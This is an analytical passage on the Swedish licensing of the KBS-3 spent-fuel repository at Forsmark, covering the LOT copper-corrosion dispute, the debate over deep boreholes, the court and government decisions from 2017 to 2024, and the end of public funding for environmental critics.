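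The examination was fairly thorough for one that depended on SKB's cooperation. SSM and Galson Sciences sent SKB written questions before each of three meetings, on project management, the handling and analysis of samples, and what the results meant. SSM's staff visited RISE and Swerim, the two research companies that had analysed the copper, and looked at samples under the microscope. In September 2020 SSM and its consultants met MKG, the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation and two corrosion researchers from KTH, Szakálos and Christofer Leygraf. MKG then sent four submissions on LOT and a separate complaint about the review.

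Two of MKG's complaints concerned openness. SKB let SSM's staff read some internal papers, including its orders to RISE and Swerim, but would not release them into SSM's public file. MKG considered these papers especially important for judging whether SKB had reported honestly. It also objected that SKB wrote the minutes of the review meetings, although SSM and Galson Sciences commented on the drafts before they were approved.

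SSM finished its report on 10 March 2021, ten months before the licence decision. In *Strålsäkerhetsmyndighetens granskning av SKB:s analys och rapportering av kopparkorrosionsresultat* (2021), it judged SKB's procedures suitable and the results reliable and of high quality. The corrosion was about what SSM had expected for the period just after closure and gave SSM no reason to change its view of the repository.

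SSM found no sign that SKB had withheld information. It added that SKB could hardly expect to hide a basic gap in its knowledge, since its legal duties would last until final closure. But canisters that corroded too fast might well fail only after closure, when SKB no longer had those duties, which weakens this argument. The three meetings and the laboratory visit support SSM's conclusion better.

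### How the critics read the same copper

MKG thought the results supported its own explanation. It asked why the hot part of A3 had lost up to 13.8 micrometres when A2 had lost at most 9.6, if both had started with the same amount of oxygen. The question was fair, especially as A3 had been slightly cooler. But corrosion at a constant rate would have removed about 32 micrometres from A3, so the increase was much closer to what SKB's explanation predicts. SSM's consultants attributed similar differences between coupons to local conditions.

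MKG also argued that SKB had counted only the copper in the clay and left out the corrosion products still attached to the tube. It wrote that including them would at least double the calculated loss. But in the cross-sections that SKB examined, the layer on the copper was less than half a micrometre thick. A layer that thin would hardly change the figure for the hot tube, though it could have been much thicker on the hottest surfaces, which nobody had examined in detail.

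The main disagreement was over when the oxygen disappeared. MKG pointed to a Swiss experiment at Mont Terri, in which a tunnel became oxygen-free within a few months, and to SKB's own REX experiment, in which bacteria consumed oxygen in groundwater within days. MKG also believed that oxygen-free groundwater had quickly filled the gap around the tube. Without the air in the gaps, the oxygen in the clay could have corroded the copper to an average depth of only about 4 micrometres. This would be enough to account for the corrosion in S2, but not quite enough for the 5-micrometre average in A3.

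SSM had contrary evidence from a test by SKB, in which oxygen disappeared in little more than a month from a set-up with bentonite and a copper heater, but declined only slowly over about a year with bentonite alone. This suggests that copper can react with oxygen before the clay consumes it. But it is unclear from SSM's account whether the bentonite on its own was also heated, and heat could have sped up the clay's own reactions.

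The corrosion products did not settle the matter either. SKB found mainly copper oxide, which forms when oxygen attacks copper. Szakálos and Leygraf replied that copper oxide is also stable without oxygen, so finding it did not prove that oxygen had caused the corrosion. One of the outside experts who reviewed SKB's report before publication thought that the oxygen had probably gone by the end of the test, but that dissolved copper from the early phase could still be corroding the metal. In that case, even after 20 years, LOT might not have reached the conditions that the repository will have for most of its life.

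In *Quality Assurance Review of the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company's LOT Experiment*, the final report of the Galson Sciences review, Hicks, Baldwin and Scully (2021) concluded that corrosion without oxygen remained a possible interpretation. Nobody had measured how the clay's chemistry changed during the test, so it was impossible to establish when the oxygen ran out. But most of the corrosion seemed to have happened early, and they found no evidence in LOT that SKB's explanation was wrong.

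The LOT data seem to give moderate support to SKB and none to the more alarming claims. Milkas told SSM that canisters could begin to leak after 100 years, and Szakálos and Leygraf called the corrosion catastrophic. In the two packages that lay in the rock for 20 years, the highest average rate was 0.7 micrometres a year. Even if that rate never slowed, the 5-centimetre shell would last about 70,000 years. That is far longer than 100 years but short of the 100,000 years in the safety case, so MKG was right to care about whether corrosion continued.

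Local damage is harder to dismiss. After cleaning the coupons with acid, SKB found defects up to about 80 micrometres deep. Coupons kept in dry storage throughout also had defects, up to about 20 micrometres deep, and the cleaning may have enlarged some of those on the other coupons. Szakálos and Leygraf expected deeper pits, about 100 micrometres on the hottest parts of the tubes and between 0.5 and 1 millimetre on the base plates. On 5 March 2021 MKG again asked SSM to have SKB study these surfaces. SSM completed its report five days later.

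### Disposal several kilometres down

MKG's second demand was to examine a different kind of repository, the deep borehole. An operator drills a narrow hole three to five kilometres into the bedrock, stacks canisters in the lowest part and seals the hole above them. Groundwater at that depth is often very salty and therefore heavier than the fresh water nearer the surface. It tends to stay where it is, so it would carry little radioactive material upwards from a leaking canister. A borehole relies more on depth, tight rock and still water than on copper and clay, so a canister could fail early without necessarily causing harm at the surface.

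Deep boreholes had a clear appeal for MKG because they avoid the question of whether copper will last. MKG also argued that people could reach a repository at 500 metres relatively easily, by accident or on purpose, and that KBS-3 was expensive. On its website, MKG wrote that boreholes deserved "proper consideration and evaluation" because their possible benefits appeared to be substantial, but it did not claim that Sweden could start drilling at once.

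Fergus Gibb, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, made bolder claims in a presentation for the Court (Gibb 2017). He estimated that fewer than 20 holes would hold all of Sweden's spent fuel. The holes could be 50 metres apart, so about six would fit on a football pitch, and each would cost around 60 million dollars. He calculated that borehole disposal would cost about 84,000 dollars per tonne of fuel, without packaging, compared with 476,000 dollars at Forsmark. He also thought it would be much quicker, which would leave less of the work to later generations. But Gibb was an advocate of the method, which nobody had used for spent fuel, and he was comparing his estimates with the costs of a project that SKB had planned in detail for decades.

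### What SKB and SSM objected to

SKB and SSM doubted that an operator could reliably put canisters in place in a deep borehole. Each canister would have to travel several kilometres down a narrow, water-filled hole, where nobody could see it. If one jammed halfway, it might remain at a level where the groundwater moves, and an attempt to free it could break it open. SKB has much more control at Forsmark, where it can inspect each deposition hole, check how a canister and its clay are sitting, and remove the canister if something has gone wrong.

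The other main objection to deep boreholes was that the method was immature. SKB had tested parts of KBS-3 at full scale, and regulators had reviewed several generations of its safety case. Boreholes had no comparable record. This is a sound reason for a government to prefer KBS-3 if it has to choose now, but the difference is partly a result of SKB's earlier decisions about what to study. Boreholes will stay immature if SKB, the only organisation with the duty and money to develop them, keeps working on something else.

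Advocates of deep boreholes have tried to answer the practical objections. In *Borehole disposal of spent fuel and other high-level wastes*, Gibb, Beswick and Travis argue for vertical holes with casing along their whole length, and point to major advances in deep drilling. The casing should make a canister less likely to catch on broken rock, but it does not let anyone inspect the canister at the bottom.

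### SKB's replies on paper

SKB had considered boreholes before MKG existed. In an earlier account of its choice of method and sites, SKB listed a research and development programme for very deep boreholes among its main references. In 2006 MKG published a report by Karl-Inge Åhäll on recent research into bedrock at great depth (MKG, *Rapporter om djupa borrhål*). The Council held a hearing on boreholes in March 2007. The two candidate municipalities, SKB and MKG had all wanted the Council to take up the subject, and both regulators supported the choice (KASAM, 2007).

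In 2010, the year before it applied, SKB produced three reports on its choice of method. One updated its survey of the alternatives, one compared KBS-3 with deep boreholes, and one traced the development of KBS-3. MKG had helped to keep attention on boreholes, but SKB would probably have written similar reports without MKG, because the Environmental Code requires applicants to discuss alternatives.

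In May 2012 MKG published two more reports, one by Gibb and one by Åhäll, to support demands that SKB add to its application. MKG and the Society for Nature Conservation made statements to the Court and SSM in June 2012 and October 2013, which MKG later summarised in English in a draft report (2015). In *Granskningsrapport Systemövergripande frågor* (2018), SSM concluded that, from the standpoint of radiation safety, SKB had met its obligations under the Environmental Code when it developed KBS-3 and chose the site. This judgement concerned whether SKB's choice satisfied the law, and did not require anyone to test whether boreholes might eventually be safer.

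### Why one demand was easier to meet

LOT could have threatened KBS-3 as much as any study of boreholes. If the tubes had come up badly corroded, the government would have had to ask whether copper was the right material. But SKB could retrieve the packages without first admitting any doubts. The packages were already in the rock, and SKB had always planned to retrieve them. It expected the results to confirm its assumptions, and it would learn something about the clay whatever they showed.

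Examining deep boreholes had no first step as cheap as retrieving a LOT package. The packages lay 450 metres down, but to find out how groundwater behaves at four kilometres, SKB would have had to drill that far, probably in several places. It would then have had to show that it could lower and seal canisters there. If it succeeded, it would have had to start again by finding a site, winning over a municipality and writing a new safety case, after more than 30 years of work on KBS-3. MKG could not do the work itself, because a single hole at Gibb's price would have cost more than ten times what the Nuclear Waste Fund could have paid all the environmental organisations together from 2005 to 2016.

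MKG's demand for a small experiment also failed. In November 2019 the group proposed a new, shorter round of LOT to show whether copper or the clay consumed the oxygen, a question central to the dispute. MKG thought the experiment would be neither expensive nor especially difficult. SSM answered that SKB's test with the copper heater had already served a similar purpose. MKG was still asking for the new packages in March 2021.

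## The court hearing of 2017 and the licence decisions

SKB could turn down MKG's requests for a new experiment or a study of boreholes, but it had to answer its critics in the Land and Environment Court because the Environmental Code puts the burden of proof on the applicant. If opponents submit evidence that a project fails the Code's requirements, the applicant must submit evidence to rebut it.

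SKB's application took six and a half years to reach a main hearing. The Court first asked authorities, municipalities and organisations, including MKG, Milkas and the Council, what was missing from the application, and SKB supplemented it several times. Some opponents wanted the Court to dismiss the application, but in December 2015 the Court postponed ruling on whether the environmental impact statement was adequate. According to Mark- och miljödomstolen (2018), the Court's full opinion to the government, the impact statement ran to about 300 pages, SKB's report on long-term safety to about 900, and one of SSM's submissions to about 1,000.

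### Five weeks of hearings

The hearing opened in Nacka on 5 September 2017, moved to Oskarshamn and Östhammar in October, and ended in Nacka on 26 October. Between 50 and 70 people took part. The Court also inspected Clab, the Äspö laboratory, SKB's canister laboratory and the site at Forsmark. SKB presented its application, the other parties responded, and members of the public present could also comment. According to SKB's *A week in Östhammar with focus on the environment*, local groups that attended only the week in Östhammar, such as Oss, could comment on the whole application.

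Most public bodies supported SKB or had no objection. SSM and Oskarshamn recommended approval, while Östhammar deferred its answer because it planned a referendum. Uppsala University wanted further investigation. The Council took no position, since its task was to give the government scientific advice.

The environmental organisations opposed the application. The Society for Nature Conservation and MKG, which worked together at the hearing, wanted the Court to advise against approval or, failing that, to dismiss the application without judging its merits. Milkas and Friends of the Earth asked for dismissal. About 20 individuals also opposed the project, including Karl-Inge Åhäll, who had written two of MKG's reports on boreholes. The corrosion researchers Szakálos and Leygraf took part in their own names, together with Anders Rosengren and Seshadri Seetharaman. Five other people submitted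 replies to their arguments.

Comments from abroad differed widely in how much proof they expected. Finland's radiation safety authority thought SKB could build the facilities without affecting Finland. The government of Åland, a self-governing group of Finnish islands in the Baltic, told Sweden to make sure there was indisputable scientific evidence that copper corrosion would not endanger anyone now or in the future, a standard no safety case could meet for 100,000 years.

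### What the critics argued

In MKG's *The Environmental Court’s main licensing hearing about a final repository*, the organisations warned of a large risk that the canisters would break down within 1,000 years and leave an uninhabitable zone at Forsmark. They also argued that deep boreholes might be safer and that the area's natural value was reason enough to refuse the application.

Even the highest rate of uniform corrosion that the KTH group estimated was too slow to breach the copper canisters within 1,000 years, so the warning that they could fail in that time depended on pits, cracks or brittle metal.

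The organisations criticised SSM more strongly, arguing that it knew of serious problems with the application but wanted to approve it anyway and make sure afterwards that the canister would work. They considered this unacceptable and legally questionable.

In the final week, SSM gave the Court a list of the additional information that SKB would have to submit during the stepwise review, according to SKB's *Environmental licensing is now concluded*. SSM argued that the Environmental Code case concerned general issues, while the case under the Act on Nuclear Activities focused more on safety.

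The Court therefore needed to know how much SKB had to prove at this stage. The parties had not explained their views on this in writing, so the Court asked them at the hearing. Their answers were brief, and the Court concluded that it was uncertain what the Code required. SSM wanted the Court to take into account that SKB had submitted a reference design, with many details still to be worked out. The Environmental Protection Agency thought that activities with potentially grave consequences called for a higher standard, and MKG and the Society for Nature Conservation agreed.

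### Two opinions on the same day

On 23 January 2018, SSM recommended that the government grant the licence. The Court advised that the repository was permissible only if SKB supplied more evidence about the canister and if someone clarified who would be responsible for the site in the long term. The two opinions compare as follows:

| | SSM | Land and Environment Court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Act on Nuclear Activities | Environmental Code |
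| What SKB had to show | That it had the potential to meet the safety requirements as the project developed | That the evidence already supported long-term safety |
| Research after the decision | SKB could use it in later safety reports | The Court could not take it into account |
| Remaining doubts about safety | Matters for SKB to address in later steps | Too serious, in the case of the canister, to conclude that the repository met the risk limit |
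| Advice to the government | Grant the licence | Permit the project only if SKB supplies more evidence |

The Land and Environment Court (2018) named five uncertainties about the canister in the summary of its opinion:

- general corrosion from a reaction with oxygen-free water
- pitting from a reaction with sulphide
- stress corrosion from a reaction with sulphide
- hydrogen embrittlement
- the effect of radiation on pitting, stress corrosion and hydrogen embrittlement

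The Court thought that the "sauna effect", in which groundwater can evaporate near a hot canister and leave its salt behind, might make the pitting and stress corrosion worse. According to the Court, SKB's safety analysis had left out the first four uncertainties and covered the fifth only to a limited extent. SKB had promised at the Council's 2009 seminar to include corrosion by water in its analysis, but eight years later the Court was still not satisfied with how SKB had dealt with it.

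SKB won on most other points. The Court called SKB's investigation thorough and accepted the clay, the rock and the choice of Forsmark. It also approved the environmental impact statement, including the account of alternative methods, so it rejected the organisations' arguments about boreholes and their request for dismissal. The Court's two judges, two technical councillors and two special members all agreed.

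Each side stressed the part of the opinion that suited it. MKG wrote in its *Translation into English of the Swedish Environmental Court’s opinion* that the Court had said no. SKB's *The Land and Environment Court’s statement in the environmental licensing process* began with the large parts of the application that the Court had approved, though managing director Eva Halldén conceded that SKB had not fully answered the questions about the canister. MKG was right that the Court could not support the project on the evidence it had, but the Court had also told SKB how to remedy this.

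### Why they reached different answers

The Court and SSM used the same safety limit. Under SSM's regulations, the annual risk of cancer or hereditary damage must not exceed one in a million for a representative person in the most exposed group. SSM equates this to about 1 per cent of natural background radiation. The Court adopted the limit as guidance because the Environmental Code contains no detailed rules on radiation.

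The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) and the Court differed over when SKB had to show that it could meet the limit. SSM wrote in its *Pronouncement on repository applications made to the Swedish Government* that SKB had the potential and capability to produce updated safety reports for the stepwise review. Under this approach, a gap in the evidence did not have to prevent approval if SSM expected SKB to close it. The Court did not count research that SKB would do after the government's decision. It also held that neither the provisional design nor the 70 years the work would take justified a lower standard of proof.

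For the first 1,000 years after closure, the Court required SKB to provide a full investigation, with calculations, showing that the repository would meet the risk limit. Showing that it would probably do so was not enough. For 100,000 years and beyond, the Court accepted that a full investigation was impossible, and it could tolerate remaining uncertainties if they were small taken together.

To apply this standard, the Court compared the uncertainties in the whole record, including the opponents' submissions, with those in SKB's safety analysis. It then asked whether the uncertainties SKB had left out could change the conclusion. SKB's calculated risk was well below the limit, which left some margin for error. The Court found that the omissions concerning the rock were minor and fell within this margin, but it could not conclude the same about those concerning the canister.

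SSM could, for example, treat hydrogen embrittlement as something for SKB to study further and report on at the next step. The Court had to decide on the evidence before it, so missing work on embrittlement counted against SKB. Even SSM's comments counted against SKB, because the Court took them as confirmation that uncertainties remained.

SKB argued that SSM's regulations spelled out what the Code's general rules meant for radiation safety, so a repository that satisfied the regulations could not breach those rules. MKG and the Society for Nature Conservation disputed this, and the Court rejected SKB's view. Accepting it would have brought the two reviews closer together and given the Court much less reason to depart from SSM's advice.

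The difference in law is only part of the explanation, because the Court still had to judge that the uncertainties about copper were serious. It justified a high standard of proof partly by mentioning strong objections from organisations and individuals, some of them highly competent in their fields. It probably meant the corrosion researchers, at least partly. The Court did not accept every objection. Christopher Busby, one of the individuals who opposed the project, argued that the international model for estimating radiation risks was wrong, but the Court saw no reason to change its approach.

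MKG wrote that SSM's main corrosion expert had not wanted to approve the application at that time, and that this might also have influenced the Court. The Court's summary does not mention this.

The Court did not estimate how much each uncertainty would add to the risk, but left that calculation to SKB. Published corrosion rates show that a reaction with pure water could occur and still leave most of the shell intact, so "significant uncertainty" need not mean a significant leak. The Court wanted a new assessment of the canister that included any remaining uncertainties, and a new overall result to compare with the risk limit. This was a sensible way to turn a scientific disagreement into a question a safety analyst could answer.

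### SKB returns with more evidence

The government did not have to follow either opinion. Karolina Skog, then environment and energy minister, said that no decision would come in 2018, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Diverging recommendations on Sweden's spent nuclear fuel repository* (2018). Östhammar cancelled its referendum because the government would not soon ask for the municipality's answer.

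SKB had started work without waiting for the government's invitation. In SKB's *Further documentation will provide clearer answers regarding the copper canister*, safety analyst Allan Hedin said most of the material was ready or would be ready during 2018. Some of the research was already under way for the next safety report, so the Court's opinion made SKB present it earlier. Hedin said SKB still believed none of the corrosion processes would harm long-term safety. He was writing for a hypothetical reviewer who was an expert in both corrosion and safety analysis, and he thought only a thorough review of the facts could settle the issue credibly.

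On 1 June 2018 the government invited SKB to remedy the shortcomings the Court had identified and to propose conditions for the project. The critics continued to write to the ministry, which passed their submissions on to SKB. These submissions included a presentation by Szakálos and colleagues dated 30 October 2018.

SKB submitted its supplement in the spring of 2019, and the government sent it out for comment on 25 April. Naturskyddsföreningen, Jordens Vänner and MKG addressed both licensing cases in their comments but based their legal argument mainly on the Environmental Code. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) replied on 30 September that the supplement strengthened its earlier view that SKB had the potential to meet the requirements. Because SSM had reached that view before it saw the new evidence, its reply was a less independent test than the Court's review.

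### The Council is not convinced

The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste answered SKB's supplement on 13 September 2019, in an opinion that the government later published together with the Council's *Kärnavfallsrådets yttrande gällande Ärenden om tillåtlighet enligt miljöbalken* (2021). The Council wrote that SKB had clarified important points but had not answered every question about corrosion and embrittlement. Intensive research on sulphide had begun only fairly recently, and the Council did not consider SKB's additions on the subject sufficient. It wanted to know more about the copper sulphide film that would form on the canister, because the film's properties help determine whether pits and cracks can develop and how much hydrogen enters the copper.

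The Council also raised issues beyond the Court's five points. SKB had no validated model of how copper slowly deforms under load, had not yet set a limit for hydrogen in the cast iron insert, and had not measured how the iron's strength changed with temperature. The Council warned that a cracked insert could crack the copper around it.

SSM thought the government could approve the repository if SKB resolved the remaining issues during the stepwise review. The Council replied that no scientific evidence showed that SKB would be able to do so. Further research might settle the questions, but it might also prove inadequate or show that the copper did not protect the fuel well enough.

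Nobody can guarantee the result of research, but SSM's recommendation relied on SKB being able to deliver later, so the Council was right to point out that this was an expectation and not a finding. The Council did not tell the government to refuse permission. It judged only the science and left the government to weigh legal and social considerations and the consequences of having no repository.

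If the government did approve the project, the Council wanted a condition barring SKB from depositing any spent fuel until further research had established the company's assumptions about the canister. It also wanted SSM to write more specific rules for the stepwise review before the government decided, because it considered the existing rules too general for a repository.

The Council noticed that SKB had also withdrawn an offer. At the hearing, SKB had proposed a condition requiring it to follow developments in alternative disposal methods, and the municipality had supported this. The condition would not have required SKB to drill a borehole. In the supplement, SKB saw no reason to include disposal methods, but the Council disagreed.

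### The last questions before the decision

Parliament dealt with the Court's other main condition in June 2020. Under an amendment that took effect on 1 November that year, the state has ultimate responsibility for a sealed repository and the waste in it, according to the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste's *The pronouncements*. The evidence on the canister was still disputed.

SKB had permission to store 8,000 tonnes of fuel and reactor components at Clab and expected to reach that limit in 2023. It had asked to raise the limit to 11,000 tonnes as part of the repository case. In the summer of 2021 the government proposed deciding on this request separately, so that appeals over the repository would not leave Sweden without legal storage space.

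SSM saw no legal obstacle, but warned that separating the decisions could make them harder for the public to accept. On 30 July the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste supported the separation. It argued that the government could then take the time it needed to consider the repository, including questions about conditions, preservation of information and public participation. It also insisted that Clab must not become a final repository. The government approved the extra storage on 26 August.

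This removed one of the strongest practical reasons to hurry. In September 2021 the government asked for comments on two recent studies, one on copper and one on the cast iron, and on the results from the LOT packages retrieved in 2019. SSM answered on 15 October that it had already considered the main issues the studies raised. It saw no need for more reporting from LOT and kept its view of the application.

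### Approval in January 2022

On 27 January 2022 the government approved the repository under both laws. According to the Supreme Administrative Court (2023), the government judged that SKB had satisfactorily supplied the canister information the Land and Environment Court had asked for. It also approved the environmental impact statement. Swedish law gives such decisions to the government because they involve environmental protection, jobs and regional policy, and because voters can hold politicians accountable for them.

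The government thus accepted SKB's answer to the Court but left further research to the stepwise review, much as SSM had recommended, and to the RD&D programme. The closest equivalent to the Council's condition on depositing fuel is SSM's power to withhold approval for trial operation.

SKB and SSM thought the additional work had confirmed the original case. The environmental organisations thought the government had approved the project with the main problem unsolved. MKG wrote in its *News and events* that the approval came "despite outstanding copper corrosion issues". The Council's 2019 opinion gives the organisations some support, since its members were not campaigning against the project and still found important gaps in the research after reading SKB's supplement. But these gaps do not prove that the canisters will fail, and the Council never claimed that they did.

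### The Supreme Administrative Court

In *Decision time for Sweden's final repository for spent nuclear fuel*, written before the two opinions of 2018, MKG's director, Swahn (2018), pointed out that opponents might challenge the government's decision in court. On 27 April 2022, MKG, the Society for Nature Conservation, two of the society's local branches, Friends of the Earth, and Nature and Youth Sweden asked the Supreme Administrative Court to review the decision. Swahn (2022) reported in *The Swedish Society for Nature Conservation and others requests a judicial review* that the organisations considered the remaining uncertainties about long-term safety "far too great".

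The organisations wanted the Supreme Administrative Court to overturn the decision or send it back to the government. They argued that corrosion might break the canisters and that the clay might not swell as SKB expected. They also objected to the site, partly because it was close to the Baltic and, they said, at higher risk of earthquakes. They said the impact statement did not describe alternatives well enough. They also argued that the government should have examined the effects on Natura 2000 sites, which are nature areas protected under EU law, before it declared the project permissible.

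Their chances depended heavily on the type of review. In such a case, the Supreme Administrative Court examines whether the government broke a legal rule, including whether it misjudged the facts or exceeded its legal discretion. It does not decide the case afresh. The Code's rules on knowledge, precaution and siting are broad, so the government had considerable room for judgement.

On 11 May 2023, the five justices upheld the decision. They wrote that scientifically based objections about the copper had led to new analyses, but these had not changed the conclusions about safety. They added that research could continue for the roughly 50 years during which the repository would receive canisters. This was a notable change of emphasis from the Land and Environment Court, which had refused to count future research in SKB's favour, though the justices were deciding whether the government had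 acted lawfully, not whether SKB had proved its case.

The justices found no method that SKB could use in practice instead of KBS-3, so SKB did not have to describe deep boreholes more thoroughly. They also found that the law required an assessment of the Natura 2000 sites before the Land and Environment Court issued a permit, but not before the government declared the project permissible.

The organisations sent in further material as late as 8 May 2023, three days before the ruling, according to MKG's *The Supreme Administrative Court confirms the government's decision on the repository*. The ruling settled whether the government's approval was lawful, but not the scientific dispute.

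### The permit of 2024

The case had meanwhile returned to the Land and Environment Court, which held another main hearing in September 2024. The government had already decided that the project was permissible, so the parties argued about the permit and its conditions. The Court granted the permit on 24 October. It covers waste from Sweden's current nuclear programme, according to GPS Daily's *Swedish court grants permit to build nuclear waste burial site*.

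An enforcement order allowed SKB to start the first work at Forsmark before any appeal was decided. The appeal that followed did not overturn the permit, so SKB then needed only SSM's approval of the preliminary safety report before starting work on the rock.

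## How the support and the Council ended

The environmental organisations lost their right to money from the Nuclear Waste Fund in January 2017, a year after the Land and Environment Court announced SKB's application and seven months before its main hearing opened. They then depended on the state budget for seven years, until the government ended that support too, a year after the Council's mandate expired.

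### Why the Fund could not pay for a court case

When the government reviewed the financing rules in 2016, it considered letting the Fund pay until the government had decided on the repository. It rejected the idea in bill 2016/17:199 because, according to Miljödepartementet, it thought this could conflict with the Environmental Code. The Code makes each side in a permit case pay its own legal costs, and the Fund would have used money from the industry to pay the costs of the industry's opponents.

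The objection was reasonable but not conclusive. The Code governs what the parties can claim from each other, whereas a state authority would have paid the organisations under a separate law. A court might have accepted that argument. But the government had defended the scheme in 2004 by distinguishing between preparing an impact statement and arguing a case, and it could hardly drop that distinction just as the case was reaching court.

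The same bill let municipalities charge the Fund for the work of deciding whether to use their veto. The government found it illogical for the industry to pay for the state's part of the examination but not for the municipalities'. The two positions are consistent, since a municipality considering its veto is making a public decision, not litigating.

### A grant renewed every year

Tax money avoided the problem of legal costs, so the government put a grant for the organisations in the 2017 budget. Its size hardly changed after the first year, but the permitted uses grew:

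| Budget year | Most that organisations could share | What they could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | SEK 2.5 million | Questions about the siting of facilities for spent fuel |
| 2018–2019 | SEK 3 million | "Long-term" support for work on spent fuel and other radioactive waste |
| 2020–2021 | SEK 3 million | Work on the same subjects in Sweden and internationally |
| 2022 | SEK 3 million | Taking part in and working on national and international questions about the same waste |

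MKG could now use the grant to work on waste from dismantled reactors and, from 2020, to take part in Nuclear Transparency Watch, an international organisation. The grant still did not cover consultations under the Espoo Convention, which deals with projects that affect other countries, though MKG spent only a few hours a year on them.

The government called the support "long-term" in its instructions for 2018 and 2019, although it had to budget the money again each year. It dropped the word in 2020. A yearly grant could keep an office open, but the office could not promise a specialist several years of work or plan for a review that would last into the 2030s.

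### Paid to read but not to reply

Meanwhile, the municipalities' access to the Fund was shrinking. After the National Debt Office took over decisions on payments in 2018, it refused several costs that Östhammar wanted the Fund to cover. The law allowed a municipality to charge the Fund only for deciding on its veto and informing the public. Studying SKB's RD&D programme counted as informing the public, since a municipality has to understand a subject before it can explain it, but writing formal comments on the programme for SSM did not.

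Östhammar appealed to the government, which sided with the Debt Office in April 2019 and again in July 2021. The refusals also covered replies to SSM's consultations, international work, and efforts to preserve information for future generations. After the government's decision in January 2022, Östhammar could no longer claim money on the basis of its veto either, so it could claim only for public information.

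Oss, the local group in Östhammar, lost its Fund money under the same strict reading. The government had accepted the municipality's payments to local groups and confirmed this in the 2004 bill that created the national support. In 2021 it went back to its original statement that organisations were not meant to benefit. The Debt Office probably had the better legal argument, because the law never mentioned such payments, but for more than 15 years everyone involved, including the government, had treated them as allowed.

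### The proposal of July 2022

On 22 January 2019 the Council wrote to the environment ministry, asking it to restore the organisations' access to the Fund. It proposed changing the law so that the Fund could support them throughout the examination of the repository. MKG made a similar request in April, but also wanted the Fund to cover transport, demolition, the preservation of information and other radioactive waste. In November the two municipalities asked for their own costs to be covered at every stage until closure. The main argument for using the Fund was that, unlike the annual grant, it would let the organisations build up knowledge over many years.

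The ministry took more than three years to respond. In July 2022, six months after the government had granted the licence, Miljödepartementet proposed that the Fund should pay the organisations again, on these terms:

- The money would cover work on the safety reports in the stepwise review and on SKB's annual meetings about local environmental matters.
- An organisation would need 100 members instead of 1,000.
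- Support would continue until the repository entered routine operation, which the ministry expected around 2038.
- The annual ceilings would stay the same.
- The Debt Office would handle the applications and could reclaim money that an organisation had not used as intended.

Even at the ceiling of SEK 3.5 million a year for all organisations combined, 15 years of support would have cost about SEK 53 million, or 0.035 per cent of the whole project's estimated cost of SEK 150 billion. The ministry also wanted to keep a state grant for international work and other kinds of waste, which the Fund would not cover.

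To comply with the rule on legal costs, the ministry ruled out funding for the permit case in the Land and Environment Court and for any appeal against the permit. But it thought the Fund might pay for work on appeals against SSM's decisions in the stepwise review. The Council had argued that organisations might be able to bring such appeals under the Aarhus Convention, which gives the public rights to take part in environmental decisions and challenge them in court. Funding this work would have revived the 2016 objection that the industry was paying for legal action against its own project.

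A bigger weakness was that no law gave the organisations any part in the stepwise review. A government inquiry had proposed in 2019 that SSM should consult those affected at each step, but the government had not yet acted on it. The ministry thought the organisations could receive the money before that happened, because they would keep it only if they did the work.

The argument would have been stronger for the RD&D programme. SSM already invited comments on the programme from all parts of society, and the organisations had reviewed it for many years. The ministry proposed that the Fund should pay municipalities to review it but did not list this among the organisations' tasks, though they might have included it under a general heading about following questions on spent fuel.

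### Did only the industry object?

In its account of how its office closed, MKG wrote that only the nuclear power industry had not wanted the funding to continue. The replies to the ministry's proposal mostly support this. According to *Finansiering av kommuners medverkan i frågor om slutförvar* (Regeringen, 2023), the bill the government later put to parliament, those in favour or without objections included the Council, both municipalities and the county administrations of Halland, Kalmar and Uppsala. Those against included SKB and two of its owners, Vattenfall and Sydkraft Nuclear Power. They argued that the organisations had no designated role in the rest of the process and that it was unreasonable to make the industry pay for them.

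The bill names one more opponent, Kvalitativ kärnavfallsinformation ("quality nuclear waste information"), which is not one of the nuclear companies. The Debt Office had no objection in principle but wanted clearer rules.

In its reply of 7 October, *Promemorian Långsiktig finansiering av kommuners och ideella föreningars medverkan* (Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten, 2022), the regulator SSM welcomed the organisations' involvement but wanted the government to define their role before the Fund paid them again. It objected to the ministry's description of the stepwise review as a continued examination of SKB's application. SSM argued that once the government had granted the licence, it was supervising a licence holder, and that outsiders did not have a role in supervision comparable to their role in licensing.

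SSM also asked what the organisations would be able to read. During the licensing they could study the documents that the Court made public. They would lose that source when the case ended, and no form of cooperation would give them access to classified information.

On 23 November SSM took a harder line in its *Skrivelse angående PM Långsiktig finansiering av kommuners och ideella organisationers medverkan* (2022). It wrote that the principles of administrative law did not allow it to gather views from individuals or organisations when it made these decisions. SSM said the government should therefore first analyse whether they could have any influence at all, and parliament should write their role into the relevant laws by the time it approved the money.

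Other points in SSM's two letters favoured the organisations. SSM supported the lower membership requirement. It opposed a condition that applicants must have taken part in the earlier consultations, because those had ended in 2010 and the condition would shut out new groups. It also thought some funding might be necessary even after the repository was in routine operation.

SSM also wanted to stop distributing the state grant, because it saw an "obvious" conflict between deciding on SKB's safety reports and checking how SKB's critics spent the money. It supported the ministry's plan to give the task to the Environmental Protection Agency. The conflict had existed since 2005, and the remedy came when the grant was about to end.

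MKG was therefore right that no public authority rejected the money outright, but it left out SSM's reply, which did most to complicate the proposal. SSM acknowledged that its view meant postponing support from the Fund. Its concern was serious, because there is little point in paying people to comment on reports they cannot see, in a process that has no room for their comments. But the government could equally have responded by making room for those comments, as its own inquiry had suggested three years before.

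### Why the government left the organisations out

The government that had published the proposal lost power after the election of September 2022. In February 2023 MKG learned that the 2024 budget would contain no money for environmental organisations' work on nuclear waste. The new government did not present its bill until 23 November. By then MKG had spent much of the year closing down its office on a reduced grant. Parliament could still have restored access to the Fund, but not in time to save the office.

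The government gave several reasons for leaving the organisations out. The law allowed the Fund to support their work on siting a repository, and the government had now settled the site. It said the project had entered "a new, more technical" phase. The public could follow it largely through the municipalities, which would get wider access to the Fund. Organisations that wanted to continue could apply for the Environmental Protection Agency's general grants, which go to groups that help meet Sweden's environmental objectives.

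The argument about a more technical phase is odd, because MKG had been the most technical of the critics. It had focused mainly on corrosion, the LOT packages and disposal in deep boreholes. In the same bill, the government expected the RD&D programme to deal with decisive questions, including further research on the canister and the rock. If outside specialists were useful while the government was weighing general descriptions of the repository, it is hard to see why they would be less useful when SKB had to show that the details worked.

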